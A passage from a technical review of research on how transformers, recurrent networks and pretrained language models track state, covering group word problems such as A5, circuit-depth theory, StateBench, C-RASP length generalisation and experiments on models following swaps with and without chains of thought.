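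However, transformers also needed more layers for longer lists in A4 × Z5, which a circuit of constant depth can solve. At a given depth, they did at least as well on A4 × Z5 as on A5. Merrill and colleagues suggested that transformers might be able to compute only part of TC0, with A4 × Z5 outside that part, or that a solution of constant depth might exist but be hard to learn.

A theorem in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes the first explanation less likely. It shows that transformers with log precision and a fixed number of layers can solve the word problem of any solvable group. The proof assumes idealised attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions, and it is unknown whether transformers with softmax attention can do the same.

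The construction uses eight layers for each commutative piece of prime order. A4 × Z5 has four such pieces (two of order 2, one of order 3 and one of order 5), so 32 layers are enough for lists of any length. That is more than most small experiments use, but fewer can be enough. Z60 also has four pieces, and He and colleagues found that transformers with four layers could solve it on lists of 128 elements.

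### How far two, four and eight layers can follow a list

He and colleagues measured the limit more precisely. They trained transformers with two, four or eight layers, each with vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention heads. Training took 6,000 steps for lists of up to 32 elements and 10,000 for lists of 64 or 128, with 256 new random lists in each step. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because even at length 8 training included only about 1.5 million of the 170 trillion possible lists.

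Four-layer models that learned to write the running products as a chain reached an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for guessing. Guessing is the ceiling for A5, but the same models also fell to guessing on Z60, where the ceiling is 1. They had only learned to find the answer in a chain, so their failure without one is little evidence about depth.

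The same caveat applies to a test with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. On lists of 32 elements, the trained models were right 71 to 80 per cent of the time with a chain of thought and were at chance without it.

Models that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought provide better evidence about depth. These models output the running product at every position in a single forward pass. On A5, accuracy on the final product collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 elements with four. With eight layers, it was still 89 per cent at 64 elements.

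They also measured how far into a list each model kept track, counting the positions up to the point where accuracy first fell below 90 per cent. Two layers tracked about 8 elements, four layers about 30, and eight layers about 110. For two and four layers, this number stayed nearly the same however long the whole list was. The models evidently did not fail because long lists as a whole confused them, since they still got the early positions right. (The eight-layer models tracked 110 elements in longer lists, so their 89 per cent at 64 elements probably reflects imperfect training rather than a depth limit.)

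This is the pattern a depth limit should produce. But the result doesn't completely separate depth from size, because all the models had the same width, so the eight-layer models had four times as many parameters in their layers as the two-layer models.

### Does each extra layer double the length?

The tracked length should double with every extra layer if the model merges neighbours in a balanced tree, but grow only in proportion to the number of layers if it multiplies from left to right. The following table takes the measured value for two layers as the starting point for both predictions:

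| Layers | Elements tracked on A5 | Left to right | Doubling with each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | about 110 | 32 | 512 |

The four-layer result is very close to the tree prediction. But going from four to eight layers multiplied the tracked length by less than 4, while a tree would multiply it by 16. Across the three measurements, the length grew roughly with the square of the number of layers, faster than left-to-right multiplication but more slowly than a tree.

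The last comparison is not a full test of the tree method, because the longest lists had 128 elements and no model could have shown that it tracked 512. Still, a model that could track 512 elements should have tracked all 128, and the eight-layer models stopped a little short. Insufficient training may be the reason, since the training budget was already too small for commutative groups at 256 elements. Testing whether growth slows down would require longer lists and much more training. A tree is also only one possible method, and the tracked length alone can't show which method a model uses internally.

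Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can solve the word problem of any finite group if their number of layers grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the list. When they trained transformers on A5, the depth needed also grew roughly in proportion to log n, and adding width was a much less efficient way to handle longer lists. These results support the idea that the limit on A5 comes from depth and not just from the number of parameters, and they imply that a modest increase in depth can let a transformer handle much longer lists.

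### Failures that depth doesn't explain

On A4 × Z5, the models that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought stayed at 25 per cent accuracy on lists of 128 elements, although 100 per cent was possible. A model that can only count would also score 25 per cent. The trained models almost always narrowed the answer to the right four candidates, but then chose among them at random.

He and colleagues conclude that training didn't find the rest of the shallow solution. Four layers might also be too few, because A4 × Z5 needs two stages of counting and Z60 needs only one. But the results on A5 suggest that insufficient depth isn't the whole explanation. The 25 per cent is an average over all positions from the 16th onwards, in lists of 64 and 128 elements. If the models had been right up to position 30, as four-layer models were on A5, their average for lists of 64 would have been nearly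 50 per cent.

A tree works equally well for both groups, since only the multiplication table changes. So if the A5 models used a tree or another method based on looking up products, the same network could have tracked the first 30 elements of A4 × Z5 as well. But it did worse on A4 × Z5, which is easier in theory. This may be because counting raises accuracy on A4 × Z5 from 1/60 to 1/4 early on and training then gets stuck there, while A5 has no such partial solution.

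Merrill and colleagues didn't see this reversal, as their transformers did at least as well on A4 × Z5 as on A5. They had added the complete multiplication table to the training data, which may have made a lookup-based method easier to learn. If so, the result on A4 × Z5 depends on details of training unrelated to circuit depth.

The S5 results of He and colleagues also need careful interpretation. The predicted accuracy is 1.7 per cent with the even-or-odd shortcut and 0.8 per cent with blind guessing. Among four-layer models without a chain, those that had learned to tell even from odd permutations scored between 1.5 and 2.0 per cent, and nearly all the others scored between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent.

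Two of the three models trained on lists of just 16 elements also scored about 1/60, so this result is weaker evidence for the theory than its exact match suggests. Four layers can track about 30 elements of A5, and a tree needs no more rounds for S5, so depth probably wasn't the limit at length 16. But the multiplication table of S5 is four times as large, and the training budget was the same. The models probably failed at that length because they hadn't learned to multiply in S5, which would also produce a score of 1/60.

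He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write shorter chains that included only every second, fourth or eighth running product, and so on. All of these models stayed at the guessing baseline on A5, and only the full chain worked. The paper presents this as evidence that a chain helps only if it grows with the input, although a chain with every second product also grows with the input, at half the length of the full chain. Each step of that chain multiplies the running product by two new elements, which is far less than four layers can do in one pass. The models more likely failed because they got no label for the products they had to skip. Models trained only on final answers fail even on eight elements of Z60.

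### Four levels of state tracking

Word problems of groups leave out overwriting, a very common kind of update. If a program sets x to 4 and then to 2, no further update can recover the 4 from the 2. Groups can't describe this because every element of a group has an inverse, but monoids can, since they need only an associative multiplication and an identity.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts the word problems of finite monoids into four levels. It relies on Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every finite monoid can be broken into simple building blocks, a bit like factorising a number into primes.

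| Level | Typical update | Building blocks |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once, as in "let x = 4" | A switch that can only be turned once |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite a variable with a new value | A memory cell that can be reset |
| Solvable | Change a variable using its own value, as in "x = x + 5" | Memory cells and addition modulo a prime |
| General | Swap the values of two variables | All of these, plus groups such as A5 |

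Each level includes the ones above it in the table. Assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, the first three levels together contain exactly the finite state-tracking problems in TC0, so a transformer answering in one pass should have difficulty at the general level. The limits are tighter at lower precision. In the standard model of softmax attention at constant precision, transformers can solve exactly the r-trivial problems. If only the sums inside attention have higher precision, they can solve some aperiodic problems but not all.

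StateBench, the benchmark based on these levels, starts from a program that swaps variables and overwrites some of them with constants. Three easier versions replace every swap with another update. One adds a number to the variable, another writes the value the swap would have copied, and the easiest always writes the variable's initial value. All four versions have the same number of variables and the same positions for the updates, so differences in accuracy should come from the kind of update.

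The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on programs with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on programs with up to 64,000. Some transformers used rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode each token's position, and others had no position encoding. The researchers also tested Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture whose memory is a matrix that changes with every token, and hybrids of Gated DeltaNet and transformers.

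Both kinds of transformer learned the r-trivial and aperiodic problems at the lengths they had trained on. Without position encoding, accuracy began to fall as soon as programs were longer than in training. With rotary embeddings, accuracy didn't fall until programs were about ten times as long as in training, or roughly 2,500 updates. Depth can't explain the failure on r-trivial problems, because a single fixed-depth transformer can solve such a problem at every length, even with constant precision. In the r-trivial version of StateBench, variables never change value, so any assignment to a variable gives the answer. The trained models had learned a solution that worked for short programs but not for long ones.

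Gated DeltaNet and the hybrids had almost no trouble with the first three levels, even at 64,000 updates. This was surprising for one version of Gated DeltaNet, whose updates can shrink parts of the memory but never reverse their sign. An earlier theorem had shown that such a network can't tell whether the number of identical tokens is odd or even. That theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the new paper gives an example in which rounding avoids this limit. Every number in the example is a multiple of 1/25, and the same update takes the state (9, 8)/25 to (10, 7)/25 and back. In exact arithmetic, applying the update twice would have the same effect as applying it once. The older theorem therefore doesn't rule out the trained networks' success, though nobody has shown that they use this trick.

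The transformers did worst on the general level, which they didn't fully learn even at the program lengths seen in training. Gated DeltaNet learned it perfectly at those lengths. When its updates could reverse signs, it also handled programs about ten times as long, though not the longest ones.

The transformers' failure fits the theory, but StateBench is a less specific test of it than A5. Its programs have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, and only those with 8 or 16 can involve the kind of permutation problem that theory predicts transformers will fail at, because the permutations of 2 or 4 objects form solvable groups. The models were also all the same size, so these experiments can't show whether more layers would help, as they did for A5.

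Programs at the general level were harder when more of their steps could affect the final answer, even for models that had learned to handle the training lengths. Training on such programs last made almost no difference to Gated DeltaNet, the hybrids or transformers without position encoding. It helped transformers with rotary embeddings slightly, and only at lengths they had trained on.

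## What methods do transformers learn for tracking state?

Accuracy at different depths and lengths is only indirect evidence of how a model tracks state. A model that outputs the right state after 100 updates need not have computed the state after 50. For parity, it can add up the ones and check whether the total is odd. On short inputs, it can memorise answers or look up the combined effect of several updates at once. These methods give the same outputs as a step-by-step simulation until the inputs are longer than the training examples or differ from them in some other way.

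### Shortcuts for finite automata

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out which parallel shortcuts exist for finite automata. A finite automaton has a finite set of states Q and changes state according to a fixed rule δ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here σₜ is the input symbol at step t, and qₜ is the state after that step. A transformer that computes these states one after another needs T layers for T steps. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than T.

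"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that about log T layers are enough to simulate any finite automaton on an input of T symbols. Each symbol defines a function from states to states, and the network composes neighbouring functions in a balanced tree, just as it would multiply permutations. The functions don't need inverses, so the method also handles updates that overwrite a value.

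If all the groups inside the automaton are solvable, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with T. The proof breaks the automaton into Krohn and Rhodes's building blocks, which here are memory cells and counters that wrap around. A single layer can simulate either kind of block. However, the bound on the number of layers is on the order of |Q|² log |Q|, which is several hundred for an automaton with 12 states. A tree over 100 symbols needs only 7 rounds, so at the lengths people test, the constant-depth solution may be no shallower than the tree.

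Some automata have much shorter solutions. One example is an agent that moves left and right along a row of cells and stays put when it hits a wall. Two layers are enough for any number of cells and steps, if the network has a max-pooling operation that standard transformers lack. The first layer adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the agent was at a wall, since earlier moves don't affect its current position. In a trained four-layer model, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that matched both parts. Some spread their attention evenly, as a sum requires, and others attended to recent contacts with a wall but not to anything earlier. They didn't claim that trained models follow their constructions in general.

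### What training finds, and where it breaks

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. Each input had 100 random symbols, and the model had to output the state after every symbol. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every automaton, given enough layers:

| Automaton | States | Solvable | Fewest layers with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 5 | 5 | Yes | 2 |
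| Row of nine cells with walls | 9 | Yes | 2 |
| A4 | 12 | Yes | 10 |
| S4 | 24 | Yes | 13 |
| A5 | 60 | No | 7 |
| S5 | 120 | No | 13 |

This order doesn't follow the complexity classes. A4 is solvable and is a subgroup of A5, yet it needed more layers than A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to train on because each label carries more information. The number of possible input symbols also differed, with two for A4, three for A5, and eight for S4 and S5. The table shows that training can find shortcuts for all of these automata, but it doesn't reliably show which ones are harder.

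Training was also unstable. On addition modulo 4 with 15 layers, the best run was almost perfect, while the median run reached 64 per cent.

The solutions broke down on unusual inputs. In the training strings for parity, each bit was a one with probability 1/2. When Liu and colleagues changed this probability in the test strings, accuracy fell, and the transformers failed on strings whose total number of ones had been rare in training. A model that counts would fail this way, because attention can add up the ones in any string, but the feed-forward layer has learned whether a total is odd or even only for totals that appeared in training. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy.

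Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers at random, so that training covered every position in the test, helped but didn't solve the problem. A transformer that wrote down the state after each step and had its attention biased towards recent tokens handled both the unusual and the longer strings perfectly.

### Four candidate algorithms

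*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examined the internals of language models to see which method they had learned. The study trained models from Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small open language models, starting from either pretrained or random weights. The models learned to output the running product at every position in lists of 100 permutations, drawn from either S3 (the six permutations of three objects) or S5 (the 120 permutations of five objects).

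A transformer might use one of four algorithms to compute the product of a sequence of permutations. The sequential algorithm multiplies in one more permutation per layer, from left to right. The parallel algorithm finds the whole product in a fixed number of layers by counting, which is possible for S3 but probably not for S5. The associative algorithm multiplies neighbouring blocks of permutations together in a tree. The parity-associative algorithm first counts the odd permutations to find whether the product is even or odd, then uses a tree to work out the rest.

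To see how the associative algorithm works, take the instructions P, Q and R from the first section, followed by P again. Each cell below shows what the permutation stored at that position does to the row A B C D E:

| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: C A B D E | P: C A B D E | P: C A B D E |
| 2 | Q: B A C E D | PQ: A C B E D | PQ: A C B E D |
| 3 | R: A B E C D | QR: B A D C E | PQR: A C D B E |
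| 4 | P: C A B D E | RP: E A B C D | PQRP: D A C B E |

In layer 1, each position combines its permutation with the previous one. At position 4, this gives R followed by P, which moves the last object to the front and the others one place to the right. In layer 2, each position combines its result with the result from two positions back. Position 4 applies its move to A C B E D, the row from position 2, and gets the final answer, D A C B E. Position 4 doesn't use the row after three instructions, which position 3 computes at the same time.

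Layer l combines the product at position t with the product at position t − 2^(l−1). Position t then holds the product of the last 2^l permutations, or of all the permutations so far if there are fewer.

### How to tell the algorithms apart

One of the two main tools Li, Guo and Andreas used was a probe, a small linear classifier trained to predict the running product, or just whether it is even or odd, from a model's activations at a given layer. In the example, a perfect probe would find the correct product at two positions after layer 1 and at all four after layer 2.

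A probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it, so the researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed the first permutation in a list, which changes the answer, and reran the model. During the rerun, they replaced one layer's activations at positions 1 to t with those from the original run, and measured how far the output moved back towards the original answer. If they changed the first P in the example, restoring the answer would require patching position 1 in the input, positions 1 and 2 after layer 1, or all four positions after layer 2.

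| Algorithm | Where a probe finds the correct product after layer l | Positions to patch to restore the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The first l positions | One more with each layer |
| Parallel | Everywhere, after a fixed number of layers | Jumps from the first position to the whole list |
| Associative | The first 2^l positions | Doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | As for associative, but even or odd is readable everywhere early on | Doubles if both lists have the same parity, otherwise jumps to the whole list |

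Pythia-160M, the main model, was unlikely to use the sequential algorithm because it has 12 layers and the lists had 100 elements. S3 is the more interesting case because all three of the other methods could work for it.

### What Pythia and GPT-2 learned

Some models matched the associative algorithm, and the rest matched the parity-associative algorithm. Both groups appeared for S3 and S5, and probing and patching always classified each model the same way.

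Parity-associative models also had attention heads that focused on odd permutations. In one such model trained on S3, a head gave significantly more attention to odd than to even permutations at 90 per cent of list lengths. No head in the associative models did so at more than 6 per cent of lengths. In those models, the strongest attention links roughly formed a tree, and several trees seemed to overlap.

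A shallow circuit can solve S3 in two stages of counting, but no model used this fully parallel method. Parity-associative models learned the first stage and then used a tree for the rest. The models that He and colleagues trained on A4 × Z5 also learned to count, but didn't learn to complete the answer.

Li, Guo and Andreas point out that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm. It is especially unclear how parity-associative models merge the part of the product that counting does not determine. On S3, the activations separated neatly into parity and three further clusters, but on S5 the researchers could identify only part of the structure, and the models may rely partly on memorisation.

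The algorithm a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and hardly at all on its size. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the parity-associative one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they were pretrained. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned.

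The researchers could also steer which method a model learned. Models first trained to predict only whether the product was even or odd learned the parity-associative method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models trained from scratch always learned the associative method if they first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents where certain permutations tended to occur together. Documents with random permutations had no such effect.

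Associative models learned faster and usually generalized better to longer lists. Parity-associative models learned to predict the product's parity over the full 100 elements before they could predict the product itself, and on longer lists their accuracy on the product fell before their accuracy on parity. But both kinds were nearly perfect only up to about the training length, after which accuracy fell steeply.

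A likely explanation for this drop is that training on 100 elements doesn't teach the model all the steps it needs for longer lists. Beyond 128 elements, for example, the tree has to combine positions 128 places apart, which never happens in a list of 100. The number of layers doesn't explain the drop, since a tree with 12 layers could cover 4,096 elements.

### Which solutions extend to longer inputs

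*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact criterion for which finite-state tasks transformers should learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs. The criterion uses C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, compare a weighted sum of such counts with a fixed number, and use the result as a condition in a later step.

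*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) showed that, under an idealised model of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on every task that can be expressed in C-RASP. In its experiments, whether a task could be expressed in C-RASP also predicted this generalisation much better than older measures of complexity, including membership in AC0.

A typical C-RASP task is checking nested brackets up to a fixed depth. At every position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, and it counts how often the difference is negative or too large. Yang and colleagues proved that every finite-state task in C-RASP can be built from bracket counters like this, where each counter can use the results of earlier ones. They also gave an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a task belongs to the class.

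Parity is not in C-RASP, because no fixed set of thresholds separates odd counts from even ones when counts can be arbitrarily large. The class contains no nontrivial group word problem, so it excludes S3, Z60 and A4 × Z5 as well as A5. It also excludes the basic memory cell, which requires reporting the last value written even if irrelevant symbols come afterwards.

Transformers of constant depth can express solutions to many of these tasks, but trained models don't learn them. One reason is that these solutions can depend on input length, since the expressivity theorems allow a different network for each length. In the constant-depth construction of Liu and colleagues, the feed-forward layers get wider as the input length T grows, because finding the remainder of larger counts takes more neurons. A network can therefore fit strings of length 50 without the extra neurons that length 500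 requires. A C-RASP program, by contrast, uses the same thresholds at every length.

Two tasks that look almost identical can fall on opposite sides of the boundary. For example, one task may use strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other strings built from ab and aabb. In both, a program can track the number of a's minus the number of b's, which returns to 0 after every block.

When the blocks are ab and bbaa, this difference is −1 after both b and bba, but the next letter must be b in the first case and a in the second. The program can distinguish the two cases by also counting the b's that brought the difference to −1 and subtracting the number that brought it to −2. The result is 1 after the first b of a bbaa block and 0 everywhere else.

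When strings are built from the blocks ab and aabb, the number of a's minus the number of b's is 1 both after a and after aab. The corresponding total now grows with every ab block, so no fixed threshold works, and no other count helps. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on both tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols. The models generalised to longer strings on the first task but not on the second.

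They then extended the experiment to 125 tasks, again training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Models stayed close to perfect on the tasks in C-RASP, but accuracy on the others fell quickly beyond the training length. Using ten times as much training data, or training on strings of up to 200 symbols, didn't change the pattern.

For each task, the researchers chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings. The failures are more convincing because even the best settings didn't help, but the successes don't show what typical training produces. The models had no position encoding, and a separator after every symbol prevented them from reading the state directly off the latest symbol. Position encodings should let models generalise on more tasks, but not on parity.

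The StateBench results in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* only partly fit this account. R-trivial tasks are all in C-RASP, yet transformers without position encoding, the kind that Yang and colleagues tested, didn't generalise to longer programs even on these tasks. Their settings weren't tuned separately for each task, so training may have missed a solution that exists. The fact that a task is in C-RASP therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular trained transformer will generalise.

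## Can pretrained language models track state without writing it down?

The transformers in the previous two sections each learned a single task from a very large number of examples. A pretrained language model learns from general text and has to get the task's rules and starting state from its prompt. In most published tests, open-weight models that answer without writing out intermediate steps lose track after two or three updates that depend on each other. Small transformers trained for the task can follow far more updates, so the circuit theorems are unlikely to explain this failure.

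### Swapping a few objects

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested open-weight models on a puzzle. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps between two boxes. The model writes the full arrangement after every swap in the chain condition, and only the final arrangement in the direct condition. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing succeeds 4.2 per cent of the time. Xin disabled thinking in Alibaba's Qwen3 models by giving them an empty thinking block.

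| Model | Direct, 2 swaps | Direct, 4 to 24 swaps | With a chain, 24 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 5% | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 4% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 5% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 4% | 42% |

Larger models did better on two swaps, but none of them did noticeably better than guessing on four or more.

If the swaps are random, one third of the two-swap problems are very easy, because they either repeat the same swap, which cancels out, or swap two separate pairs of boxes. A model can solve these without following any letter from one box to a second and then to a third. Qwen3-14B scored well above one third, so it must at least sometimes combine two overlapping swaps in a single pass.

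Qwen3-14B's accuracy drops too sharply after two swaps to be explained by independent mistakes at each step. If the model handled every swap correctly with the same probability, its 58 per cent on two swaps would imply about 76 per cent on one and 34 per cent on four. Its actual accuracy on four swaps was close to chance. A limit on how many dependent steps the model can do in one pass would fit this better. But the limit can't come from the boundary between TC0 and NC1, because the permutations of four objects form a solvable group. Qwen3-14B's 40 layers aren't obviously too few either, since Liu and colleagues trained 13-layer transformers that followed permutations of four objects for 100 steps.

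Xin also tested whether models that write a chain keep track of the boxes separately from the chain, by replacing one arrangement in it with a wrong one and letting the model continue. Qwen3-14B carried on from the wrong arrangement in 99.6 per cent of cases, and no model returned to the correct one more than 6 per cent of the time. The models evidently had no correct record of the state to use instead, although Xin points out that they might still have computed something internally that didn't affect their answers.

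Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, measured accuracy after every number of updates from 0 to 10. In one of their tasks, HandSwap, three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and two of them swap at each step. In another, Lights, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. These are the results for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 50 problems per depth:

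| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandSwap, no chain requested | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| HandSwap, with a chain | 100% | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| Lights, no chain requested | 100% | 96% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 68% |
| Lights, with a chain | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The perfect scores at zero updates show that the model understood the question. After only three swaps on HandSwap, its accuracy was close to the roughly one in three expected from guessing.

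Without a chain, the model did much better on Lights than on HandSwap, even allowing for the higher guessing baseline of about one half. Each switch always turns a given light on or always turns it off, so the light's final state depends only on the last press that affects it. A model can find that press in one lookup, however many presses came before it. In HandSwap, the effect of each swap depends on the earlier ones. Both tasks are in TC0, so their circuit class doesn't predict this difference, but the number of dependent steps does.

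GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored at least 90 per cent at every depth on all three tasks, even when Rezaee and colleagues didn't ask it to reason. But it apparently reasoned anyway, since the correlation between the length of its replies and the number of updates was 0.85 without the instruction to reason and 0.91 with it. Its scores therefore don't measure what it can do in a single pass. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation without the instruction was 0.35, so a few of its replies may also have contained reasoning, and its accuracy in one pass may be slightly lower than the table suggests.

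### A5 in words

He and colleagues gave the word problem of A5 to four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They named the 60 elements after orientations of an object, such as "Upright-North". The prompt gives the starting orientation, a list of 4 to 16 rotations, and a line for each listed rotation stating where it takes each of the 60 orientations. The model has to name the final orientation.

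The models first wrote a chain of up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers then measured accuracy with this chain and with the same number of filler tokens in its place. They used the same names and the same prompt for Z60 and A4 × Z5. Two further controls were a coin that someone either flips or leaves alone at each step, and a task of counting marked items in a longer and longer text. Each cell below gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on 200 problems, first with its chain and then with filler:

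| Task | Length 4 | Length 8 | Length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% / 1% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Z60 | 60% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| A4 × Z5 | 65% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |
| Coin | 64% / 56% | 72% / 44% | 91% / 48% |
| Counting marked items | 99% / 97% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% |

Without a chain of thought, no model scored more than 3 per cent on A5 at any length, compared with 1.7 per cent for guessing. Using filler instead of closing the thinking block immediately made no difference. The models also scored near the guessing rate on Z60 and A4 × Z5.

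The scores with a chain were also surprisingly low. Chains shorter than 512 tokens didn't help, and beyond eight rotations no model scored more than 7.5 per cent even with its full chain. Writing down 12 orientations takes far fewer than the 2,048 tokens allowed, but Qwen3 models often write much more than they need to, and some may have run out of tokens before they finished. The 62 per cent at length 4 may therefore underestimate what Qwen3-32B can do when it writes its steps.

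### Can depth explain the failure on four rotations?

Four rotations take at most four sequential lookups. In each lookup, the model has to find the line for the next rotation and then the entry for the current orientation. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Qwen3-32B has 64, which leaves 9 and 16 layers per lookup.

A balanced tree would take only two rounds, but the prompt has no line for the last two rotations combined, so the model would have to work out all 60 entries of that line in parallel to merge them. Going from left to right is more natural, and it should fit into 64 layers even though it takes more rounds.

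He and colleagues' own transformers tracked about eight elements of A5 in one pass with only two layers. The comparison with Qwen3 is not quite fair, because those models had learned the multiplication table during training and received each element as a single token. Qwen3 has to find the right entry among up to 240 similar ones in the prompt, and the names can take several tokens each. These lookups need more layers than a multiplication stored in the weights, and some of a language model's layers may not be usable for them. Language models may therefore have a practical limit on the number of successive lookups, but the theorems about A5 don't describe it.

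A pretrained transformer can still learn to track permutations. Li, Guo and Andreas started from a pretrained 12-layer Pythia model and trained it to follow 100 permutations of five objects in a single pass. Qwen3 seems instead to lack a learned method that works for rules given in a prompt.

He and colleagues conclude that all their results exactly match their theorems' predictions. That is too strong for the Qwen3 experiment. A two-layer network can solve A5 with four rotations, so the ceiling for a network with at least 36 layers should be close to 1, but the Qwen3 models are far below it.

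The ceiling is also 1 for Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the models did just as badly. He et al. did not expect this or the drop on the counting task. They acknowledge in an appendix that the theorems don't establish how far below its ceiling a model can fall.

The two solvable groups are also harder in this form than they look, because a model would have to work out from the lines in the prompt which number each orientation stands for before it could use the counting shortcut for Z60. Without a shortcut, all three groups require the same lookups. The equal scores suggest that the models go through the rotations one by one when they write a chain of thought, as He and colleagues also conclude, and that they can't do this without one.

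The coin problem is more revealing. A model only has to determine whether the number of flips is odd or even, and four steps allow only 16 sequences. Yet with filler, Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B all scored 46 per cent at length 4, 49 at length 6, 47 at length 8 and 49 at length 16. Identical scores at every length would be very unlikely if the three models were computing the answer. They probably gave the same answer, such as "heads", every time. If so, the forced answers show only the models' default and are little evidence of how many steps they can compute.

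The experiment also doesn't test a single rotation lookup, so it can't separate the difficulty of combining lookups from the difficulty of doing one. If a model got each lookup right 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all four less than 3 per cent of the time. It would then fail mostly because it couldn't reliably find entries in the prompt. The counting results also suggest that combining steps may not be the main difficulty. Counting doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, but with filler Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 97 per cent at length 4 to 17 per cent at length 16.

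### Pretrained models on StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses StateBench, the benchmark with four levels of state tracking from set-once variables to swaps. The paper compares Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers and should not have the theoretical problem. The researchers also pretrained several smaller models on the same kind of text. The models had to choose the correct final state from five candidates, so chance accuracy is 20 per cent.

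Almost all the models did well when variables never changed value. When programs overwrote variables, the two 7B models reached about 90 per cent, and accuracy fell on longer programs. When programs contained swaps, every model scored at the guessing baseline at every length.

The shortest programs have eight assignments. Each swap takes three, because the program first copies one value into a temporary variable, so these programs contain at most two complete swaps. The failure therefore starts at lengths where neither the TC0 boundary nor the number of layers should matter much.

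The hybrid's failure is even harder to attribute to its architecture. Gated DeltaNet layers like the ones it uses can in theory track any finite state, and hybrids with only 275 million parameters learned the swap programs at the training lengths when trained on them directly. A hybrid with 7 billion parameters could represent the solution too, but pretraining on ordinary text evidently didn't teach it a solution it could apply here.

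The recurrent layers do seem to help with simpler kinds of tracking. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the probabilities that the same two models assign to each next token. The hybrid predicted most types of token better, especially content words such as nouns and verbs. It also did better on artificial texts that required remembering which of two people had a certain attribute. But the attributes never change, so the model only has to remember a fact, not apply a series of updates.

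### The wording of the problem

StateBench presented every problem in six formats, including computer code, people moving between rooms, lights changing colour, and cubes being repainted. The updates were the same in each format, so algebraic difficulty can't explain a difference in performance between them.

Accuracy differed greatly between prompt formats. In one format, the prompt tells the model to enter numbers into spreadsheet cells and copy them from cell to cell. Another imitates RULER, a test of long-context recall, and hides statements about "special magic numbers" in unrelated text. On variables that are set only once, small models were almost perfect in the RULER format but close to guessing in the spreadsheet format. The 7B models could also handle longer inputs in the RULER format, even though it contains more irrelevant text. One possible reason is that the models had seen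 more text like this in training.

The 7B models' results in the previous section use each model's best format, so they are generous estimates. This strengthens the finding on swaps, since no format brought accuracy above guessing. It also means a low score from a single format, such as the orientation prompts of He and colleagues, could partly reflect the wording.

Xin ran into the same problem while designing the box puzzle. In early versions with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost every written step wrong. Accuracy improved after Xin numbered the boxes and had the models repeat each swap before writing the new arrangement. Even in the final version, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.2 per cent when it answered directly on puzzles with four or more swaps. This is much worse than guessing, so the model probably failed to write a valid arrangement most of the time.

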